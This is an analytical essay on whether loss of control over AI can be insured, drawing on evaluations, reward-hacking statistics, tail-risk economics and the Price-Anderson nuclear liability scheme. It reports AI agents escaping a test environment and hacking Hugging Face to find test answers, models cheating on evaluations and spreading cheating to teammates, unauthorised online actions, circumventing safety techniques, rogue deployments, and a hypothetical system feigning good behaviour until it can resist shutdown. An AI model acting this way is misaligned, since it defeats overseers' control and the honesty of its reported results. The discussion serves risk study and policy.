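METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether this was happening at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR discloses this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*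 (2026), and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Faster research makes the premise about capability more likely to come true soon, but it isn't evidence about whether a more capable system would try to resist human control.

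The premise about aims has mostly relied on laboratory tests, and critics reasonably question what those tests measure, since a model that schemes in a contrived scenario may only be reproducing a pattern from its training text. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, the two studies of autonomous replication had opposite results, and the evidence on situational awareness (whether a model understands what it is and its situation) tended to count against it. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. Three of the paper's six authors, including the lead author, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against these risks,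 so they are unlikely to have understated the evidence.

Uuk and colleagues reply that "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that the risk is unlikely. They covered only systems available up to mid-2025. They also argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour, because the tests would themselves be dangerous. That is a fair point, but the lack of such tests makes the premise harder to prove or refute.

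A system with bad aims can do little if it has no access to anything important. Developers can restrict what an agent may do, watch its actions and shut it down, whatever its aims. Replit, for example, separated live databases from those under development. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, but they expect economic and strategic pressure to push companies to grant more. Developers already depend on their own models. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work (reported in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that the models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, which may make their alignment harder to measure.

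METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without anyone knowing. This is serious evidence against relying on safeguards alone, but a few agents running unnoticed for a while would be a much less severe loss of control than a system nobody can shut down.

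People have so far been able to reverse every failure of this kind, and a large one would alert companies and governments long before it became permanent. But past failures may be a misleading sample. A system capable enough to foresee its own shutdown might behave well until it expected to resist successfully, so people would catch only the less capable systems early. This argument is logically sound, but it means that good behaviour could never be strong evidence against it.

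People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a loss of control that accumulates as people come to depend on AI and stop taking part in the institutions that govern them. A bank or a power company might still be able to switch off its AI systems but have nobody left who could do the work without them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could cause enough disruption for people to lose control, even if the AI didn't gain control of anything. Neither route depends on the premise about unintended aims, which is the hardest to establish, but both leave more time to notice the problem and change course.

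The conclusion depends on all four premises, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a chance of about 6%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. To reach that range through this argument alone, each premise would need a chance of roughly 56% to 71%. Chances that high are more plausible because the premises are connected. A system capable enough to resist correction would also be better at defeating safeguards and preventing people from undoing the damage.

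### What 2026 models have done

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research investigated, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 700 of them communicated and worked together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

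An insurer could treat the Hugging Face hack as a bounded harm because it had one main victim, investigators traced it to a particular company's AI agents, and it ended. It is also the best real-world example so far of the behaviour that makes people worry about loss of control, since the agents pursued something nobody had asked for, outside the limits their developer had set.

Researchers call the underlying behaviour reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, without doing the task properly. The security startup Gray Swan tested 20 models for it in 25 scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA,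 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a developer's choices seem to make a large difference. Gray Swan lists reward hacking under "loss of control", one of its catastrophic risks, but an agent that games a test is usually still under its user's control. A better reason for concern is that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour, according to InternetUA's account of a study Anthropic published in August 2026.

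Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models cheated in cybersecurity evaluations without being prompted to. It counts any action outside the permitted scope or against an explicit rule as cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. AISI also warns that the consequences could grow as models improve, even if the rate of cheating stays the same, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Another August 2026 report, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes agents that took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

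None of this shows that a catastrophe is developing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evidence of particular abilities that could contribute to loss of control, not of current systems' ability to cause it in full. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get test answers, and people could still stop them and reconstruct what they had done. The findings do show that leading developers can't yet reliably make their models follow the rules they set. That supports a weak form of the premise about aims, in which models take forbidden shortcuts to finish a task. The stronger form, in which they pursue lasting goals of their own, remains mostly theoretical.

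### Loss of control and the conditions of insurability

The textbook conditions of insurability give very different results for a malfunction and for the two more severe grades that Stix and colleagues describe:

| Condition | A malfunction, as at Replit | Bounded loss of control | Strict loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar, independent exposures | Mostly met | Fails, because copies of a model share its faults | Fails, because everyone shares one exposure |
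| Accidental loss | Met | Arguable if the developer knew the danger | Arguable if the developer knew the danger |
| Definite time, place, cause and amount | Met | Doubtful | Fails |
| Calculable chance of loss | Within reach | Fails, with no past losses | Fails, with no possible record |
| Affordable premium | Met | Only with a low policy limit | No meaningful premium |
| No threat to the insurer's solvency | Met | Fails | Fails, with no insurer left |

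Even small losses may not be independent if agents work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An insurer that tested one agent and then covered a company running hundreds of them together could badly underestimate its claims.

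The lack of a loss history is a more lasting problem for loss of control than for other new risks. An insurer that knows little about chatbot defamation can sell small policies and learn from the claims. It can't learn about human extinction that way, because any insurer still around to check the records will find no such loss, however high the risk has been. Gradual loss of control raises a separate problem, because if people cede decisions to AI systems over ten years, no single date marks the loss and nobody could determine which year's policy should pay.

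A loss of control with bounded damage is uninsurable mainly because of the capital needed to cover it. If an event would cost $1 trillion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, which large technology companies could together afford. But an insurer that promised to pay the whole loss would need access to about $1 trillion, and all the world's reinsurers together have $648 billion.

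A low price for insurance against human extinction would not be evidence that extinction is unlikely. At $10 million per death, the death of 8 billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss. Yet an insurer could sell this cover for almost nothing, because no claimants or courts would be left to enforce a payout. The insurer's expected payout would be zero whether the risk was one in a billion or one in ten.

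### An unusual warning to investors

Anthropic's S-1 warns investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", even though shareholders could not collect after an extinction. It acknowledges that people within the company share this concern, and warns that increasingly autonomous systems could do harm at scale through misalignment or self-preserving behaviour. Nolan, a technology reporter at Fortune, calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company trying to go public, but adds that they are not very surprising, because the company has talked about such risks for years.

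Financial commentators had expected something like this. In September 2026, before the filing became public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and offered a satirical draft. One of its jokes, about investors who value a company by its "terminal value" (the share of its worth that comes from the distant future), points to a real difficulty. An investor can protect against one company's bankruptcy by owning shares in others, but no portfolio protects against a catastrophe that destroys them all. Investors therefore have little reason to price the risk of extinction into shares, and insurance premiums leave it out for much the same reason.

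Lawyers usually include such warnings to protect the company from investors' lawsuits. That reason fits the smaller catastrophes in the phrase better than it fits extinction, after which no investors would be left to bring a lawsuit. Another plausible explanation is that Amodei had publicly given a double-digit chance of disaster. If the filing had left this out, investors could have complained that the company concealed what its chief executive believed. The phrase is good evidence that people at Anthropic take the risk seriously, but it doesn't add to their reasons for doing so.

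### Whether small failures can price the large risk

Advocates of insurance can accept that nobody will insure loss of control and still think that insurers can help prevent it. If small and large failures have the same causes, the price of covering small failures also indicates the risk of large ones, and a developer that wants lower premiums for its customers will work to prevent both. Trout and colleagues propose using performance test scores as near-actuarial data, so that insurers could charge more for AI systems that tend to cheat, even before many claims have come in.

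The incentive could be substantial. Suppose a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a year, and one in 1,000 cheating runs causes a $10,000 loss. If Gray Swan's cheating rates held in ordinary use, expected losses would be $8,000 a year with GPT-6.2 Astra, $41,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $628,000 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Few customers would choose Gemini 3.8 Flash if their premiums reflected that loss.

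Rough data on small failures already exist. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI model labelled 40.7% of them as causing no real damage, 38.1% as causing recoverable losses, 17.1% as costly to repair and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones. An insurer could still compare the reports with its own claims, but couldn't use them to predict how often something a million times worse would happen.

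The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster shows that a record of minor incidents can be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. On the day of the explosion, managers were visiting the rig to mark seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. That record mostly reflected how well the crew avoided falls and crushed fingers, while the blowout came from failures in controlling the well. Using AI systems' cheating on tasks to estimate the risk that they will resist shutdown has the same weakness if the two behaviors have different causes. Anthropic's August study suggests that the causes overlap, which helps the insurance argument but is otherwise worrying.

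Insurers pay only for failures that somebody discovers, so a model that learned to cheat without leaving traces would look safer and could earn lower premiums. Testers would need to detect such concealment, which Anthropic's S-1 suggests may be getting harder. Premiums based on insured losses also leave out the far larger harm above the policy limit, which is one reason Weil would have courts add damages for near misses.

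An insurance price would be most useful for the agents that developers run inside their own companies, because those agents are the most capable and do the research that produces their successors. Insurers also have the least data on them. A customer who loses a database files a claim, but when a developer's internal agent misbehaves, there may be no outside victim and the developer may have no reason to tell an insurer. The Hugging Face hack became public because the agents attacked another company. If they had cheated only on OpenAI's own tests, no insurer would have received a claim.

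## Whether rare catastrophes outweigh frequent harms

Everyday AI failures happen constantly, but a loss of control over AI has never happened, so insurance claims provide little evidence of how likely it is. Whether most AI harms are locally bounded and insurable depends on whether "most harms" means most events or most of the expected loss, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

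### When nearly every event is local but half the loss is not

Suppose AI systems cause 100,000 separate incidents a year at $100,000 each, for a total of $10 billion. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, about half of what COVID-19 cost the United States. The expected cost of the catastrophe is also $10 billion a year. On average there would be one catastrophe for every 100 million incidents, so practically every event would be local, but catastrophes would still account for half the expected loss.

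Someone who lived with these risks for 40 years would have a 96% chance of seeing losses only from local incidents and never from the catastrophe. An insurer with 40 years of claims files would have the same chance of holding records of local losses alone.

These are round numbers, chosen to balance, but economists have found a similar split in climate change. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss to the tail of the distribution. The UN's climate panel calls outcomes with a chance of up to 5% "extremely unlikely", and Quiggin points out that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash in a given year, are that unlikely. The comparison is limited because 5% is fifty times the chance in the AI example, and climate scientists can estimate it with physical models.

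### What four clean years prove

No AI catastrophe has happened in the four years since ChatGPT came out. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is a constant p, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 53%. At the usual 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only yearly chances above about 53%. Ruling out a yearly chance of 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

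Here is how the $10 trillion catastrophe compares with the $10 billion of everyday harm at different yearly chances:

| Yearly chance | Expected cost per year | Share of all expected loss | Clean years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 trillion | 99% | About 28 |
| 1% | $100 billion | 91% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | 50% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | 9% | About 30,000 |

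Which side of the dispute is right about expected loss depends on which of the last three rows is correct, and no one can determine that from the record alone within a lifetime.

Four years without a catastrophe is only slight evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thought a 1% and a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe were equally likely when ChatGPT came out should now put the probability of the 1% figure at about 49%.

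Even that assumes the chance has stayed constant, although attackers and defenders have both gained much better tools since 2023. The incident index doesn't help, because a fall in the rate of ordinary failures doesn't reveal the chance of an event that has never appeared in the data.

### How heavy tails work

Researchers can sometimes estimate the frequency of an event nobody has seen by extrapolating from smaller ones. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, give the example of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the Philadelphia region, where none has been recorded. The method requires a rule for how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

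The simplest such rule is the Pareto distribution, a type of power law. If m is the smallest loss it applies to, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times rarer. With an index of 3, it is 1,000 times rarer, so each tenfold range of loss sizes adds a hundredth as much to the expected loss as the range below it. With an index of 1.1, it is only about 13 times rarer, so each range adds 79% as much as the one below it.

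For any index above 1, the largest fraction q of events carries a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss:

| Tail index | How much rarer a loss ten times as large is | Share of expected loss from the largest 1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | 5% |
| 2 | 100 times | 10% |
| 1.24 | 17 times | 41% |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 66% |
| 1 or less | 10 times or less | No finite expected loss |

In the bottom row, each step up in size adds at least as much to the expected loss as the last, so the sum grows without limit. With an index of 0.8, a record ten times as long would typically show an average loss about 80% higher. Real losses are limited by how much there is to destroy, but the expected loss then depends on where the analyst sets that limit. At the same index, raising the limit tenfold raises the expected loss by about 60%.

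### Which index the data support

There is no estimate of the tail index for AI losses so far. The largest public collections of incidents rarely record losses in money. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that rates severity on an ordered scale for each of ten kinds of harm. It ranks the kinds of harm by how concentrated the ratings are, with environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms at the top. But an ordered scale doesn't show whether a "severe" incident is ten times or 10,000 times as bad as a "minor" one, and the tail index depends on that difference.

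Researchers can assign a number to each severity grade, but their choice of numbers determines how heavy the tail looks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does this for self-driving vehicles, giving "substantial" incidents a weight of 10. Only three incidents received that grade, far too few to establish the shape of the tail, and 96% were negligible or minor. The number of incidents had stabilised, but the weighted total showed a marginally significant rise, so simple counts may understate how the risk is changing.

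Cyber losses are the closest substitute for AI losses with usable data, and estimates of their tail index fall on both sides of 1. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) puts the index at 1.24 and concludes that cyber risk as a whole is insurable, because the expected loss is finite and an insurer can charge for it. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) mostly found indices below 1 in losses from 2008 to 2020 and warns that this could jeopardise insurability. A review, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), cites two studies with estimates between 0.6 and 0.7.

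Those estimates describe cyber losses in general, whereas Henderson and colleagues studied events that struck several organisations at once. They used a Google Gemini model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated cases and cases with a common cause, and found more than 150 shared events. Events ten times as large were five to seven times rarer, which gives an index of about 0.7 to 0.85. By extrapolation, they expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data about once every 206 years, at a cost of $100 billion to $250 billion. They call this catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with other lines of insurance.

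The estimate of 206 years comes from five years of claims, so it relies heavily on the power law holding far beyond the range of the data. Henderson and colleagues found a power law plausible, meaning only that their tests didn't reject it. They also measured size by the number of victims, and acknowledge that two events with the same number can differ tenfold in cost. Parametrix estimated the loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion, so a loss a hundred times as large would be $540 billion.

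Insurers sell policies even when the index is near or below 1. The 2024 review cites an index of about 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses and about 1 for some fire losses in Belgium. Policy limits keep the insurer's expected payout finite whatever the index is.

If AI losses resembled cyber losses, the largest 1% of events would account for at least 40% of the expected loss. The resemblance seems plausible for failures that spread through shared software, but less so for defamation or chatbots that invent refund policies. Extrapolating from small losses to large ones also assumes that the same process produces both, which is doubtful for loss of control over AI systems.

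*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) models rare failures by mixing two distributions. In its example of a warehouse robot, ordinary performance follows a distribution fitted to older machines, but with a small probability ε the outcome comes from a separate, heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose both ε and the weight of the tail, and can revise them once real data arrive. This is a sensible way to express expert opinion about rare failures, but the estimates rest on that opinion until there are data to test it.

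### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that, for some catastrophes, more data would never fully solve the problem. He started from the standard assumption that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer. Economists express this with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of consumption. A common one is −1/C, where C is consumption as a fraction of today's. Today's level scores −1, a tenth scores −10, and a hundredth scores −100.

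Total expected harm is then finite only if the chance of each disaster shrinks faster than the harm grows. If every further tenfold fall in consumption were 20 times rarer than the last, each would add half as much expected harm as the one before, and the total would be finite. If every further fall were only five times rarer, each would add twice as much, and the total would have no limit.

Weitzman's main contribution was to explain why the chance of a catastrophe might shrink too slowly, as its size grows, for the expected harm to be finite. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, extreme outcomes become rare very quickly. But nobody knows the curve's true spread, so an analyst has to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit those observations produces a different curve, called Student's t, with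 much heavier tails. Far enough into the tail, each further tenfold fall in consumption is barely rarer than the last, and the expected harm is infinite for any finite number of observations.

Weitzman called the result the "dismal theorem". He didn't think society should spend everything it has on avoiding climate change. He put a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, which makes the answer finite but dependent on the floor. In one of his examples, a life-ending catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening and counts as a fall to a thousandth of today's consumption. Expected utility is −(0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 1,000), or about −6. A guaranteed sixth of today's consumption has the same utility, so people should be willing to give up 83% of consumption to remove the risk. The same calculation gives 33% if the floor is a hundredth of today's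 consumption, and 98% if it is a ten-thousandth.

The theorem has an exception. If a risk can damage only one small part of what a person or a society owns, Weitzman writes, exposure is naturally limited and a heavy tail matters much less. The first side says roughly this about frontier AI, but to use the exception it needs good reasons to think the damage has a ceiling, and a record without disasters is not such a reason. Weitzman thought such reasons existed for genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tested countless mutations. For asteroids, he relied on known orbits and past collisions. He listed "runaway computer systems" among the other possible catastrophes but considered climate change more worrying, and called this judgment little more than intuition.

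### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, answered the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009). He agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many cases do not meet. He details his objections in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

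In Nordhaus's simplified version, a heavy tail produces the infinite result only if people's aversion to risk, measured by a standard coefficient, exceeds one plus the tail index. The function −1/C has a coefficient of 2. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated an index of about 4.2 for the severe ones. Even an index of 3 would require a coefficient of at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. The evidence is less reassuring for declines of more than 70%, where the index was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error.

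Nordhaus also thinks the utility function leads to absurd choices. Suppose it cost $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend most of that sum or more, no matter how small the chance of impact, even if it were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus would treat extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad.

Nordhaus distinguishes strong tail dominance, in which the best policy keeps changing as analysts consider ever rarer events, from a weak form, in which rare events matter a great deal but the best policy eventually stops changing. For example, a planner might calculate how far from a fault it is safe to build given the worst earthquake in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for 1,000 and 10,000 years. Under weak dominance, the safe distance grows for a while and then stops growing. Nordhaus finds no convincing case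 of the strong form but still urges close attention to rare disasters, including "robotic enslavement". The published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), concludes that no universal rule determines when to apply cost-benefit analysis.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already responded to the first version of Nordhaus's critique. He accepted that real societies would not pay an infinite amount, but argued that removing the infinity does not solve the practical problem, because the result still depends on obscure assumptions about the worst outcomes. He also noted that Nordhaus's own climate models use the kind of utility function the critique objects to.

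Nordhaus seems right that infinite losses are a poor basis for policy, but Weitzman also seems right that a finite answer can still be arbitrary, as the three answers of 33%, 83% and 98% illustrate. Nordhaus's data on national disasters are also of limited use for a global AI catastrophe, because a ruined country could still get trade and aid from its neighbours, which would be impossible if the whole world were ruined. But Weitzman's theorem provides no evidence that an AI catastrophe is likely or even possible, since it applies only if one accepts that the possible damage has no known upper limit.

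### Objections to letting the tail decide

Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have no agreed basis. In their Knight Institute essay, they also argue that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits society loses by restricting AI, and that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the $10 trillion example, annual probability estimates of 0.01% to 1% give an expected cost of $1 billion to $100 billion a year, which could justify either a small research programme or a large new regulatory system.

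The AI Futures Project replies that nobody can calculate the risk of nuclear war either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider that risk speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, which nobody can model precisely either. These are fair replies to the idea that policy should ignore a risk because nobody can calculate it. But they don't include an estimate of the risk, and there has been one nuclear war to learn from.

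Another objection is that a large enough imagined loss can justify almost anything. If human extinction counts as an $80 quadrillion loss, even a one-in-a-million yearly chance has an expected cost of $80 billion a year. Someone could defend nearly any restriction by asserting that it removes such a chance, and nobody could check the claim. Opponents could claim just as easily that the restriction would delay a cure for the next pandemic. Weitzman shared some of this worry. He asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if taken too literally, and how to compare the catastrophic risks of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power.

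The objection is much weaker when the loss is finite and moderate. Eliminating a 0.1% annual chance of a $10 trillion loss would save $10 billion a year in expected losses, and a policy that removed a tenth of that risk would save $1 billion a year. These amounts limit the costs that the risk can justify. Advocates of a policy therefore need to show how much of the risk it would remove, which is often the weakest part of their case.

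Everyday harms also deserve attention because they are certain. If a regulator halves the $10 billion of ordinary losses in the example, people are $5 billion better off every year, and the regulator can check whether the policy worked. Money spent on preventing the catastrophe would probably show no visible result in anyone's lifetime, even if well spent. A government that focuses only on rare catastrophes could also neglect fraud victims for decades because of an estimate that later proves 100 times too high. These are good reasons to keep reducing everyday harms, but they don't establish that the next dollar should go there, since some remedies for ordinary losses are already in place.

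### Irreversibility and the cost of being wrong

People can correct most everyday mistakes. An insurer that underprices chatbot errors can raise its premiums next year, and a court can revise a bad rule. Weitzman thought that "wait and see" would be a reasonable climate policy if the damage were as easy to reverse, but about 35% of the carbon dioxide that people add to the air is still there after 100 years, and 20% after 1,000. The comparable cases in AI are dangerous model weights that anyone can download and systems that nobody can shut down. An outage at a model provider, however large, isn't comparable because it can be reversed.

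Precautions can also be hard to reverse. Weitzman admits that large investments in clean energy might prove partly unnecessary, and an AI licensing system could outlast the fears that led to it because the companies holding licences would defend it. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prefer measures that governments can undo, such as testing requirements with an expiry date.

Comparing the costs of being wrong can help decide whether to take a precaution when the exact probability of a catastrophe is unknown. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. It pays for itself if the yearly chance is above 0.04%. If the true chance is zero, society wastes $80 billion over 40 years. If the true chance is 1%, the precaution prevents $50 billion of expected losses every year. Someone who thinks these two cases are equally likely should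 clearly buy it. Someone nearly certain that the chance is below 0.04% should not, so the calculation reduces the disagreement but does not resolve it.

Comparing expected dollar losses also understates the harm of a catastrophe if losses hurt more as people get poorer. A large economy can lose $10 billion every year and keep growing, but a sudden loss of $10 trillion could push millions of people into poverty. This argument doesn't depend on Weitzman's infinite result. People accept the same reasoning when they pay more than their expected loss for insurance against ruin.

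Weitzman's own comparison was the Cuban missile crisis. The world escaped nuclear war in 1962, but he thought people had been right to worry about it. The AI Futures Project gives more ordinary examples of the harm from preparing late, such as antibiotic resistance, which earlier restraint in prescribing would have slowed. However, it includes only problems that occurred, and a fair count would also include expensive preparations for problems that never arose.

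### The largest loss and the largest gap

It may make more sense to build policy around the harms that present institutions can't handle. Both sides tend to argue as if it should be built around whichever kind of harm has the larger expected loss. Suppose the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe is only 0.01%, for an expected cost of $1 billion, against $10 billion for everyday harms. If courts, regulators and insurers prevent or compensate 80% of the everyday loss, $2 billion is left unhandled. Almost all of the catastrophe's cost would be left unhandled, because private insurers can be relied on to bear at most about $50 billion, which is 0.5% of $10 trillion. The catastrophe would then make up 9% of the total expected loss but about a third of the unhandled loss.

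Someone could agree that everyday harms are the larger problem and still want new institutions mainly for catastrophes. Trout and colleagues come close to this view, since they want purpose-built institutions for societal-scale risks.

This way of choosing can also favour everyday harms. The 80% figure is an assumption, and probably too high for harms that people don't notice or can't afford to sue over, such as discrimination by hiring software. If existing institutions handled only 30% of everyday losses, the gap there would be $7 billion, and the catastrophe would make up an eighth of the total. Better complaint systems and class actions might then do more good than a catastrophe fund.

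A gap also matters for policy only if somebody can narrow it. Nordhaus observes that if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy. Compensation is useless after a permanent loss of control, so only prevention counts there, but after a $100 billion disaster that leaves governments and courts standing, it matters a great deal who pays and how soon. Trout and colleagues warn that such a disaster could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. After the attacks of September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Governments and insurers could reduce this further economic damage by agreeing beforehand on who would pay, even if they never agreed on how likely the disaster was.

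## Arrangements for losses too large to insure

A company that causes an AI disaster can lose only what it owns, and any agreement about who would pay has to account for this limit. Suppose a developer's assets and insurance come to $20 billion, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million. A safety measure that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would save society an average of $1 billion a year but save the developer only $10 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not adopt it.

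This is the judgment-proof problem. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives other reasons why AI companies may take too little care. They are competing for a huge market, and rivals benefit from any safety research that one company pays for. A serious accident at one company would also hurt the reputation of all of them, so each would rather let the others pay to prevent it. (Trout, who also led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company but did this research before joining.)

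### How the nuclear industry shares the cost of an accident

Several proposals for AI borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the American law of 1957 on nuclear accidents. Companies had hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, so the law capped what they could owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures as of July 2025:

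- The owner of each site buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
- If a court finds that this may still be too little, the owners pay up to 5% more, which adds about $750 million.

After a $10 billion accident, the site's own insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners would pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments "retrospective premiums" because owners pay them only after an accident, so the $15 billion is promised but not held in a fund.

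The layers add up to about $16.3 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the government as a third layer above that, and CSIS also describes it as backing the other two. The NRC describes a weaker commitment, in which Congress will determine whether more disaster relief is required. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) recounts that the original law did put a federal guarantee above the private insurance.

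The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant drew on only the first layer. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers had $140 million available. They quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. That is good evidence that the scheme can pay for a moderate accident, but nobody has yet had to collect $15 billion from reactor owners. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost well over $100 billion including cleanup, far more than all the American layers together.

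### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts this law to developers of frontier AI. The proposal covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so they could sue only the developer. Liability would also be capped, and the law would require the developer to carry insurance.

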